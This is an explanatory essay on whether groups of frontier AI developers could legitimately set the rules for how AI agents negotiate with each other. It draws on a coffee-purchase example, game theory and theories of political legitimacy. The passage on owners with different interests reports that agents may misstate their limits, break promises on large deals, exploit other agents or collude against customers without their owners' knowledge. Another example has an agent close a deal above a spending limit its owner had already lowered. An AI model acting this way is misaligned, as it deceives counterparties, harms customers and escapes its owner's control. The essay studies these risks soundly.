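# Should groups of leading AI developers set the rules for how AI agents deal with each other?

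## What the rules would cover and who might write them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf, such as buying, negotiating, or writing and running code. Most of today's agents combine a large language model with software that lets the model plan a step, carry it out with the tools its owner has connected, check the result and plan again. Companies first used agents internally, for code and paperwork. Their suppliers and customers have been doing the same, so one company's agent increasingly deals with another's. Because no person reads every message, somebody has to decide what counts as a fair offer, a binding commitment or a breach. These rules could come from a group of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of the day or models close to them. Whether such a group could rightly make rules for everyone else's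 agents is a question about both bargaining and authority.

### A purchase between two agents

Suppose a café chain uses an agent to buy a month's coffee from a roaster, which sells through an agent that runs on a different developer's model. The chain would pay up to $1,000, the roaster would accept anything above $700, and each agent has been given only its own company's limit. Any price between those figures leaves both companies better off than no sale.

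That gives the agents a $300 gain to divide. At $850 each side gets half, but an agent that bargains harder or bluffs about its limit might take nearly all of it. A shared rule could call for an even split, forbid false statements about limits, or leave the price to haggling, which favours the side with the better haggler.

Midway through the talks, the chain's agent writes that it could do $850 for delivery on the third. The roaster's agent answers yes and sets the stock aside. The roaster now believes it has a sale. The chain may regard the message as only a way to test the price, or may never have given its agent the power to commit it at that price. A rule could fix which words or data field commit an owner, and how long an offer stands.

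If the roaster's agent promises delivery on the third and then sells the coffee to a higher bidder, the chain's agent could demand compensation, refuse to deal with the roaster again, or warn other buyers' agents. But if the lorry was merely late, any of these responses may cost both companies a useful trading partner. So a rule on breach would need to cover what evidence is enough, which response is proportionate and when the matter is closed.

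Rules of this kind are interaction norms: shared rules for how agents behave towards each other.

The case is close to current practice, though not yet common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf within preset limits. The suppliers still negotiate through people. The team also consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected separate agents by design and gave their customer-facing agents little freedom. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes more activity, reporting that more than 150 organisations have adopted the main standard for messages between agents and that some, including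 PayPal, use it in live commerce. But adopting a messaging standard is weak evidence that an organisation's agents actually negotiate, so the Australian consultations are probably the better guide to how common such negotiation is.

### Why a common protocol is not enough

A technical protocol is a shared format that lets agents exchange messages or use tools, without setting rules for how they should behave. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both, A2A standardises four things: a card that lists what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a status, the messages, and the task's output. Agents using A2A do not see each other's models,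 memory, tools or plans.

The roaster's agent could publish such a card, the chain's agent could open a task, and the two could exchange offers with every message arriving intact. That still wouldn't settle whether $850 is fair or whether "could do" commits anyone. Albayaydh and Zhao, who work at Oxford, likewise point out that both protocols cover how messages travel and how agents find each other, but that nothing in them makes a negotiation efficient, fair or hard to manipulate.

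They also ran an experiment that suggests how much room this leaves. Two language models each went through 30 trials of an auction in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so every time. The other usually came close but bid its exact value only 3.3% of the time, although the item still went to the bidder who valued it most. Two models and one simple auction are limited evidence about commerce at large, but they show that agents can behave differently even with a common format and a well-designed auction, because their conduct also depends on the underlying model.

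The missing rules might go into the protocols themselves. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five protocols for what a group of agents would need to make decisions together, and found that none provided for voting, recording dissent or passing a decision up to a human. Group decisions are a different problem from bargaining over a purchase. One of the five, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, comes closer to supporting bargaining, with separate message types to propose, accept, reject and counter. But an "accept" message shows only that an agent accepted, not whether it had the authority to do so or what its owner owes if the deal falls through. Rules for group decisions could be added through A2A's extension mechanism, but the paper found that nobody had yet tried.

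*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly finds that A2A relies on existing security mechanisms and each company's own policies to establish who an agent is and what it may do. The companies therefore need further arrangements before an agent's authority has legal effect.

Even when agents share a format for orders, they can misunderstand each other. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange one record: coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026. Both follow the format, but the buyer's agent reads the record as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues suggest an agreement between the companies on what the terms mean, which no message format provides by itself.

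### What changes when the owners differ

If the café chain had owned both agents, one for its shops and one for its warehouse, it could have given them the same goal, set each one's permissions, read both logs, tested them together and switched both off. A lopsided price would only have moved money within the company. Reid and colleagues build their analysis on this contrast. They sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, which they call federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed terms. In open environments, agents meet unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure with no central authority.

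When the agents belong to two companies, neither company can see or control the whole system. Each holds half of the record of what happened and can't inspect or test the other's agent without the other's consent. Once one company has begun to act on a deal, the other can't undo it alone.

Agents with different owners also have different interests, which can lead to failures that two agents with one owner would have little reason to produce. An agent may misstate its position to get a better price. It may keep its word through a series of small deals and break it on the large one, or find a flaw in the other agent and exploit it. According to Reid and colleagues, an agent may do any of this without its owner's orders or knowledge. Even if a company promises fair dealing in good faith, whether its agent keeps that promise depends on how the agent interprets its instructions during a negotiation.

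Their example of an unauthorised purchase shows that a dispute can arise without bad faith. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own systems. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller's agent has no way to see the correction and has done nothing wrong. The buyer's only remaining option is the marketplace's dispute process.

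Contract law has long dealt with human purchasing managers who exceed their authority, so it is unclear whether AI agents need new rules. One argument for new rules is that when both sides are automated, a deal may go through before any person can step in, while courts and arbitrators work at a human pace. Another is that deterrence is weaker, since nobody can dismiss or sue an agent, and one with no lasting identity can come back under a new name. Reid and colleagues leave open how far existing legal doctrine covers these problems, which is a reason for caution about any claim that private rules must fill the gap.

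Some of the failures hurt people who are not party to the deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) groups the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In collusion, the agents' owners usually profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no explicit channel between them. Those algorithms were not language models, but the case still matters for proposals that agents, or the companies behind them, should work out their own norms, because a norm can benefit everyone who takes part in it and harm everyone else.

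### Who might write the rules

The Australian report mostly assigns its remedies to the companies that use agents and the marketplaces where the agents meet. Their contracts can set standards of conduct, name arbitrators and allow a cancellation period. Their shared systems can require both agents to confirm the terms before either commits, record each agent's past behaviour, or put promises into self-enforcing forms such as smart contracts. These remedies work where there is a marketplace or a standing agreement. Reid and colleagues observe that in open environments no party has the standing to set rules for everyone, so any order comes from parties adopting rules voluntarily.

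A policy memo from the same summer's end covers similar ground. It grew out of a workshop in Paris where the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, brought together 40 experts. The summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action:

- Identify: standard IDs for agents and registries of models, so that someone can trace an action to whoever is accountable for it.
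- Evaluate: tests and sandboxes that show how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or fight.
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- Report: channels for reporting incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

With all five in place, the café chain could find out who is behind the roaster's agent, show that the agent went back on a deal, and perhaps recover its loss. The chain and the roaster would still need a rule for when a deal has been made. It was also unsettled who should write the rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), which announced a follow-up seminar for that September, put the question to the seminar's panel. Public bodies are one possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global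 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists work by standards and technology agencies in the United States, Singapore and China on the risks of interacting agents.

Developers matter here because they train the models. A contract can forbid an agent to bluff, but when an agent's instructions do not mention bluffing, how readily it bluffs depends heavily on its training. Many companies' agents run on the same few commercial models. A developer consortium is a group of AI developers in which the members, or people they appoint, make the decisions. If its members agreed on a norm and trained their models to follow it, they could change the behaviour of many agents at once, including agents that meet outside any marketplace.

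One of the two relevant types of existing body is a closed forum of frontier developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum admits only firms that can show they have the means to develop the most capable models or deploy them at scale. Representatives of the member firms oversee the Forum's work, and the firms' fees pay for it, according to its *Our mission* page.

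An open software foundation maintains shared code and specifications, and its members come from many industries. The Agentic AI Foundation, for example, announced 97 members in February, including JPMorgan Chase, American Express and the Chinese company Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The question is whether a body run by the leading developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum or the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could legitimately set interaction norms for agents in general. One argument in favour is expertise, since the developers know most about how their models behave and can test a rule against them before it takes effect. Another is speed. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that if nobody sets rules, whatever the models happen to do will become standard practice, and Kang and Diponegoro expected in mid-2026 that extensions to the protocols could, within six to twelve months,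 fill much of the gap they had found. But a bad rule from a consortium would become standard practice just as fast.

But the café chain, the roaster and the people who buy the coffee would have no vote, and neither would developers outside the consortium. Some of those developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so a user who dislikes a norm can try to remove it with further training. The consortium's members could respond by having their own agents refuse to deal with agents that fail its tests. That might protect customers from cheats, but it might also shut out competitors.

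Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better results when they negotiated with weaker ones. A norm that treats any price the agents agree on as fair would therefore tend to favour customers of the companies with the most capable models, which are the same companies that would write the norm.

How much it matters who writes a rule depends on the rule. The café chain and the roaster both gain if all agents write dates the same way, and neither has much reason to care which format they use. A common marker for a binding offer is nearly as harmless, although a rule that makes offers binding quickly favors the faster agent. But every way of dividing the $300 gives one side less than another way would, so it matters a good deal who writes that rule.

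## Game theory: what a group of developers can settle, and who gains

### Many stable deals and no way to choose among them

In game theory, the café chain and the roaster are players. Each picks a strategy, a plan for what to do in every possible situation, and the strategies together determine what each player earns. A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no player can earn more by changing only its own strategy.

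Suppose each company fixes in advance the one price its agent will accept, and the sale goes through only if the two prices match. If both fix on $850, neither can gain by changing its price alone, since any other price loses the sale. The same is true at $720 or $980. Every price between the two limits gives an equilibrium, so the definition of equilibrium alone is not enough to predict the price. If the chain fixes on $720 and the roaster on $980, there is no sale. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of which equilibrium the parties end up in.

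Software might offer a way out, because programs can show each other how they will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) examines what happens when they do, using a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Suppose each earns 3 if both open it and 1 if neither does. If only one opens it, that programmer earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both refuse and earn 1.

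Tennenholtz has each programmer submit a program that can read the other program's text before acting. One such program cooperates only if the other text is identical to its own. If both programmers submit it, they earn 3 each. A programmer who submits anything else earns at most 1, because the other program won't cooperate, so neither has a reason to deviate. Cooperation is then an equilibrium even though the game is played only once, with no court and no reputation at stake.

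His second theorem covers any number of players and any game with finitely many strategies. Each program contains an intended strategy for every player and a punishment for every possible deviator, which holds the deviator to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. The programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least that much. In the coffee sale, where either side can refuse to trade and neither gain nor lose, this covers every price from $700 to $1,000. Letting the programs read each other's code therefore makes many more deals stable without favouring any of them, so the price could as easily be the $980 a roaster wanted as the $720 a chain wanted.

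The construction is also fragile because the programs compare text, so one stray character makes two otherwise identical programs treat each other as cheats. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run the other program instead of comparing its text, so that programs that act alike are treated alike. Neither method fits today's commercial agents well, since the developers of most leading models keep the trained parameters secret.

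A developer consortium could supply a conformance test as a substitute, to show whether an agent follows a stated rule. Agents that passed could cooperate with one another and refuse to deal with the rest. If the test were reliable, the logic of Tennenholtz's proof would apply equally well whether the test required an even split or a lopsided one.

More credible commitments can make bargaining worse. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out that their demands total 120%.

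### When two fair agents disagree

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows why even agents built to be fair might not avoid such a clash. It studies bargaining problems, which are games with several efficient equilibria, where different players prefer different ones. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

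In one of their games, two people want to attend the same concert. If both hear Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both hear Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. A rule that maximises the total payoff selects Bach, with 5 against 4. A rule that maximises the worse-off person's payoff selects Stravinsky. A third rule, which goes back to John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It selects a coin toss between the concerts, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

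All three rules are impartial: they would select the same outcome if the two people swapped places. Impartiality rules out some demands. If one equilibrium gave payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gave 1 and 11, no impartial rule would choose the second. But where several reasonable rules remain, two companies whose agents meet can have trained them on different rules, both in good faith. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

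To test the idea, they trained simple agents with two learning methods in four games, then paired agents that had trained separately. In the two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, these agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their results fell slightly when both agents followed the same standard of fairness and steeply when their standards differed. In one of the bargaining games, some agents treated a partner's fair play by a different standard as cheating and punished it.

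As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tried giving an agent a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner is merely following another standard on the list, and if so picks again from the list. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because one that accepts either of two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

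These were small purpose-built agents in two-player games, and each knew exactly what the other stood to gain. A company's purchasing agent seldom knows that about a supplier. The experiment is still a reasonable argument for some shared rule, since a consortium could put at least one common standard on every agent's list, but it gives no reason to let the consortium choose that standard. It also suggests that a developer acting alone has an incentive to ship a stubborn agent, which may be the better argument for joint rules.

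### How a rule can spread without compulsion

A consortium cannot order outsiders' agents to follow its rule, but it may not need to. For example, suppose buyers' and sellers' agents meet at random, and each follows one of two rules for dividing the gains from a sale. Rule A splits the gains evenly, and Rule B favours the seller. If two agents follow different rules, their negotiation drags on and most of the gain is lost.

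| | Buyer's agent follows A | Buyer's agent follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent follows A | 5 each | 1 each |
| Seller's agent follows B | 1 each | Seller 7, buyer 3 |

Both rules produce a total of 10, so B is no more efficient than A. It only moves 2 from the buyer to the seller. Yet "everyone follows A" and "everyone follows B" are both equilibria, because if one agent departs from the rule everyone else follows, its payoff falls to 1.

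Now let a share *p* of sellers' agents follow B. A buyer's agent that also follows B earns 3 from those sellers and 1 from the rest, for an average of 1 + 2*p*. If it follows A, it earns 1 from those sellers and 5 from the rest, for an average of 5 − 4*p*. B is the better choice when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which is true when *p* is above 2/3. If 70% of sellers' agents follow B, a buyer's agent averages 2.4 with B and 2.2 with A, so it adopts B, even though it would earn 5 if everyone had stayed with A.

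A consortium whose models ran more than two thirds of sellers' agents could lead outside buyers to adopt a rule that is worse for them. Each buyer would adopt it freely, because it would be the sensible choice given what the sellers' agents do. Voluntary adoption is therefore weak evidence that the people who adopted a rule approve of it.

The sellers also lose from the move at first. Until the buyers switch, a seller's agent that follows B earns 1 instead of 5, a loss of 4 on each deal. After the switch it gains 2 per deal, so it needs two later deals to make up for each early one. But if the consortium announces a date and buyers believe it, they may switch on that date, and the sellers would lose almost nothing.

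Developers also sell models to both sides, which lowers the threshold. Suppose a consortium's models run the same share *s* of buyers' agents and of sellers' agents, and it sets all of them to B. An outside seller's agent then averages 1 + 6*s* with B and 5 − 4*s* with A, so B pays better once *s* passes 40%. After the outside sellers switch, an outside buyer's agent earns 3 with B but only 1 with A, so it switches too. Just over 40% of each side is enough to move the whole market to B, as long as the consortium's own buyers accept losses during the transition.

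The same power can work in the buyers' favour. If everyone starts out following B, a consortium that runs just over a third of the agents on each side can bring the market back to the even split. The outside buyers gain by switching first, and the sellers then have to follow. In this example, tipping the market towards the even rule is easier than tipping it away. But the buyers' protection depends on which rule the consortium chooses, and they have no vote in that choice.

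These figures assume that an agent follows one rule with everybody and cannot choose its partners. If a buyer's agent can see which rule a seller follows and adapt, it will accept B from any seller that insists, because 3 is better than 1. Every seller then does better by insisting, and no threshold is needed. But if buyers can also choose their sellers, they will buy from those that follow A, and competition protects them as long as enough such sellers remain. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents tip in this way. Whether any consortium reaches the threshold share depends on how much of the market its excluded rivals hold.

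### Committees, races and friendly judges

In the example, the consortium's choice of rule was a given, but its members are competitors and may want different rules. A developer whose customers mostly sell would lean towards B, and one whose customers mostly buy would lean towards A. Economists have studied a similar problem in technical standards, where all firms gain from compatible products but each wants its own design to become the standard.

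Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared ways of settling such a contest. Their model has two firms and two incompatible technologies. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. In the market they don't talk, and they reach a common standard only if one firm commits first and the other follows. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, liken the market to two people who can each grab a dollar, and the committee to a war of attrition in which both sides hold out until one gives in. The market can be quick, but both firms may commit at once to different technologies. A committee often prevents this but takes longer.

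Farrell and Saloner found that the committee reaches a common standard more often than the market and produces better results overall, even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which the firms negotiate but either may also commit to a standard on its own, does better still. For agents, this suggests that talks among developers would produce a shared rule more reliably than a race to release products first. It also suggests that developers should stay free to release agents with their own rules during the talks.

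The model can't show that the result would be fair to anyone else. It contains only two firms, with no customers or excluded rivals, so a committee of sellers that quickly agreed on rule B would count as a success in the model. Its committee also has no rules about voting or concessions, as *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) points out.

Real committees can seldom enforce what they agree. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that committees' endorsements work partly by signalling what members intend and partly by influencing what the market expects. The announced date in the example works the same way. They cite work by Rysman and Simcoe, which found that patents firms had disclosed to standards bodies received measurably more citations from later patents after an endorsement. A non-binding standard can evidently change behaviour, though citing a patent is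 very different from negotiating a price.

Standards committees take longer to agree when the commercial stakes are higher. Farrell and Simcoe also cite a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's core standards, that found decisions took longer as the internet became a commercial platform. Committees sometimes escape a deadlock by standardising only the parts on which members can compromise. A developer consortium could similarly agree on how an agent marks an offer as binding, without setting rules for how agents divide the gains.

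Another way to avoid choosing is to use a converter, which lets two systems work together while each keeps its own design. A converter could reconcile two date formats, and it might translate one system's binding offers into another's. It can't reconcile rules A and B, because a seller's claim to 7 and a buyer's claim to 5 add up to more than the 10 available. So the consortium's members have to choose a rule for dividing the gains or leave the matter open.

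A standard's sponsor may also be able to choose who judges it. Lerner and Tirole (2006) model this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. The sponsor picks from certifiers that differ in how much they care about its interests compared with those of users. The certifier examines the standard and either endorses or rejects it. Users, who can't judge the standard's quality themselves, then decide whether to adopt it.

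In a simple version of the model by Chiao and colleagues, users' benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the standard's known strength, *b* is the quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* is the value of the sponsor's concessions, such as cheaper licences. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π. The certifier endorses the standard when *a* + *b* + *c* + απ is at least zero, where α is the weight it puts on that profit. A certifier friendly to the sponsor has a high α and will approve a standard of lower quality, so its approval persuades users less.

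The sponsor of a weak standard therefore needs a tough certifier and generous concessions to win users over, while the sponsor of a strong standard can pick a friendly certifier and concede little. Chiao and colleagues checked this against nearly 60 standards bodies in computing, telecommunications and electronics. The bodies more oriented towards sponsors did demand fewer concessions, and the pattern was clearer in fields with many competing bodies, as their theory predicted. Their sample left out bodies that had already failed, and it covered licensing policies, so it offers only indirect evidence about rules of conduct.

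For agents, the sponsors would be frontier developers, and the concessions might be a more even split or a right of appeal for outsiders. A developer would need to offer fewer concessions the better its models already sell. A consortium that both wrote the rule and ran the conformance test would be about as friendly a certifier as its members could find.

In Lerner and Tirole's basic model, regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation of a more attractive one makes society worse off. But in the version that Chiao and colleagues set out, users who reject a standard get the same payoff however many others accept it. In the agent example, users lose more by refusing B with every seller that adopts it. Lerner and Tirole do extend their analysis to users who benefit from one another's adoption, but the basic model's reassuring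 results about private standards shouldn't be applied to a market that can tip toward one standard. There, users lose much of the power to refuse that keeps a friendly certifier in check.

### Changes that leave nobody worse off

A consortium might promise to make only Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit at least one party and harm none. To know whether a change qualifies, the parties have to know what would have happened without it, and they may disagree about that. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) observe in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each driver expects the other to swerve, both will reject a coin toss to decide who does. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect this even if they don't.

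Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study players who have representatives play a game for them, much as companies have AI agents negotiate for them. The players can jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies, or to value the outcomes differently from the players themselves. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes of this kind that leave no player worse off than in the original game, however the representatives would have played it. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

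Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Instead of playing this game directly, the players choose tokens marked "dare" or "swerve" and commit to milder actions and payments that depend on the tokens. If both tokens are "dare", each player now gets −2. If only one is, the player who chose it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both are "swerve", each gets 4. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged, and a representative that would have dared in the old game should dare in the new one. Each outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces, so nobody has to predict who would have swerved.

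This assumes that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. That is plausible for an ideal reasoner, but a language model might well treat a choice between tokens differently from a negotiation over coffee. A consortium would need to test the assumption on the models concerned.

A consortium that kept its promise could not move a market from rule A to rule B, because the buyer's payoff would fall from 5 to 3. That removes the most serious objection from the earlier example. But the promise also rules out changes that look harmless, such as a quick arbitration service meant only to soften disagreements. Suppose the service raised each side's payoff in a clash from 1 to 2. Buyers would then keep to A until three quarters of sellers followed B, rather than two thirds. Sellers would adopt B once 37.5% of buyers followed it, rather than 40%. Both sides would have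 less reason to give way, and a pair that would have settled on 5 each might now clash and get 2 each.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the outcomes two representatives might reach include two different efficient ones, no token game can improve on the original while keeping its shape, even if the players can commit to destroying some of their own gains. Rules A and B are two different efficient outcomes, so the result applies here. Payments between buyer and seller don't help either, because A and B both already produce the full 10.

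Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players who can sell an outside party a contract tied to the token outcome have a safe improvement available in nearly every game whose total payoff varies. In the coffee trade, for example, the buyer and seller might sell an investor the right to 8 whenever their agents' rules clash. The agents would then trade anyway and produce 10, leaving the buyer and seller with 1 each after the investor takes 8. If the investor expects a clash in one deal out of four, the right is worth about 2. The buyer and seller receive that payment in advance, on top of what they would have earned without the contract.

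They still have to divide the payment. If each side gets 1, everyone gains. If the seller takes all of it, the buyer is no worse off than before, so that division is also a safe Pareto improvement. Either division would keep a promise to make only safe improvements, so the consortium must still decide who gets what.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, instead study agents that can read each other's programs and renegotiate when their first choices would waste value. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe about each other, each does best by being willing to renegotiate at least down to its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. If A and B are the only efficient divisions, the seller is guaranteed 5 and the buyer 3, which leaves only 2 of the 10 in dispute. Without renegotiation, a clash left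 them with a total of 2.

A and B disagree only about the last 2. With 5 and 3 as the fallback, neither side risks anything by insisting on its preferred rule, so those 2 may go to waste. A consortium could prevent this by choosing a rule, but any rule it chose would favour one side.

The promise also depends on what "before" means. If everyone follows A today, a move to B fails the test. Once the market has moved to B, the test protects the sellers' 7 and blocks a return to the even split. A consortium could first use its market share to move the market to B and then make the promise, and every later change it made would pass the test.

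Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, apply similar reasoning to a principal who decides which game other people will play. The principal may want to benefit one player, all of them, or itself. A consortium that sets the rules for other companies' agents is in much the same position, and could make a change that was safe for its own revenue but not for the agents' owners.

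A change that is safe for every player can still hurt people outside the game, as the German petrol stations' algorithms hurt drivers. A rule that helped coffee roasters keep prices high could pass as safe unless the test also covered effects on the cafés and their customers.

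## Theories of legitimacy: when a private body may make rules for others

A consortium could know exactly who would gain from a rule and still have no right to impose it. Political theorists discuss that right using the term "legitimacy", which has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Acceptance and entitlement

In one sense, a body is legitimate if people widely believe that it has the right to make the rules. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), traced such beliefs to long tradition, faith in a particular ruler or trust in legal procedure. In another sense, legitimacy is a right to rule, which a body has or lacks whatever people believe. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines ruling broadly. It includes issuing rules and trying to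 get others to comply by attaching disadvantages to refusal or benefits to compliance, which a body can do without police or courts.

Compliance with a rule does not show that the rule is legitimate in either sense. The outside buyers who gave in to rule B may not have believed that anyone had the right to make them switch.

Good performance isn't enough for legitimacy either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates legitimacy from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Its main example is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should decide what everyone sees. An agent that always split gains evenly would raise a similar question, because somebody had to choose the even split.

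But a body can be legitimate without being fully just. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to make it the test of legitimacy, and that progress towards justice depends on working institutions. The café chain could therefore think a norm is somewhat unfair and still have reason to respect the body that wrote it, much as people respect a court that has ruled against them. Legitimacy gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what a particular rule requires. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, a club member has such a reason because they agreed to follow the club's rules. Outsiders have made no such agreement with a consortium, so they would need a different reason to comply.

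### Input, output and process

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) identifies two possible sources of legitimacy in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say in the rules. Output legitimacy depends on how well the rules serve those affected. To have output legitimacy, rules should deal with problems that people can't solve alone, through the market, or by voluntary cooperation, and they should come with protections against abuse of power.

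A rule on when an offer binds would have input legitimacy if the café chain and the roaster had some part in writing it, perhaps through their trade associations. It would have output legitimacy if it reduced disputed sales without giving a new advantage to whichever side has the faster agent.

Giving everyone a vote might not produce a fair rule. Scharpf argues that majority rule is justified only if the majority takes the minority's welfare into account, which depends on a shared sense of belonging. Buyers and sellers on a world market have little sense of belonging together. If every company had one vote and sellers outnumbered buyers, the sellers could vote for the rule that favoured them. Requiring unanimity would protect the buyers but might prevent any agreement.

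Another problem arises when the people who decide are not the people affected. Scharpf gives the example of Germany's central bank, whose interest-rate policy could cause unemployment in France, although nobody there had authorised it. Similarly, a consortium could be fully democratic among its members but have no authorisation from the other people its rules affect.

Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput, or process legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. It depends on whether a body works competently, answers for its decisions, makes them public and listens to affected groups. In Schmidt's account, good results can partly make up for little participation, and participation for mediocre results, but a good process makes up for neither, and a bad one damages the legitimacy that both provide. The European Commission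 under Jacques Santer, for example, negotiated successfully in the run-up to the euro, but a scandal over favouritism and improper contracts, one of which paid a commissioner's own dentist to do HIV research, overshadowed that work.

Schmidt supports the claim with cases rather than measurements, but it seems plausible for AI developers too. Publishing minutes wouldn't get the café chain to accept a rule that cost it money, while a leaked side deal among the members could discredit even an equal split. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Such a panel can help justify how a company applies its rules, but not why the company should be making them.

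Some rules need very little justification. Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, holds that power needs legitimation where it is exercised against the preferences or interests of those affected. Buchanan and Keohane likewise see no question of legitimacy in choosing which side of the road to drive on. The same applies to a shared date format.

### A standard for bodies that no electorate controls

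Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, whose rules affect people everywhere and which no electorate can vote out. They reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. The first, the consent of states, isn't enough because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. The second, the consent of democratic states, is a better test, but a weak country has little choice but to join the WTO, so its agreement is barely voluntary. People who live outside democracies would also have no voice. The third, a vote for everyone on earth, would need a worldwide political community, which doesn't exist.

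Buchanan and Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" presumes that a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democratic states, and adds three criteria. The first is minimal moral acceptability, which means the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. A body that sets rules for commerce between agents would meet this criterion easily, since overpaying for coffee, for example, doesn't violate a human right. The criterion would matter more if agents bargained over wages or rent on behalf of people with very little money.

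The next criterion, comparative benefit, is whether the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and people could switch to it without too great a burden.

An institution has integrity when it acts roughly in line with its own procedures and declared goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research on the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s repeatedly relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A consortium would have the same fault if it excused a founding member's agent from a test that it applied to a newcomer's agent.

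Insiders control most of the information about an institution, so outsiders often can't tell whether it meets these criteria. The standard therefore also requires openness. Accountability needs a standard of conduct, information about whether the institution meets it, and someone able to penalize the institution if it doesn't. But an institution can have all three and still answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, in their example, has long been highly accountable to its largest donors. Outsiders must therefore be able to challenge the accountability arrangement itself, including whose interests count.

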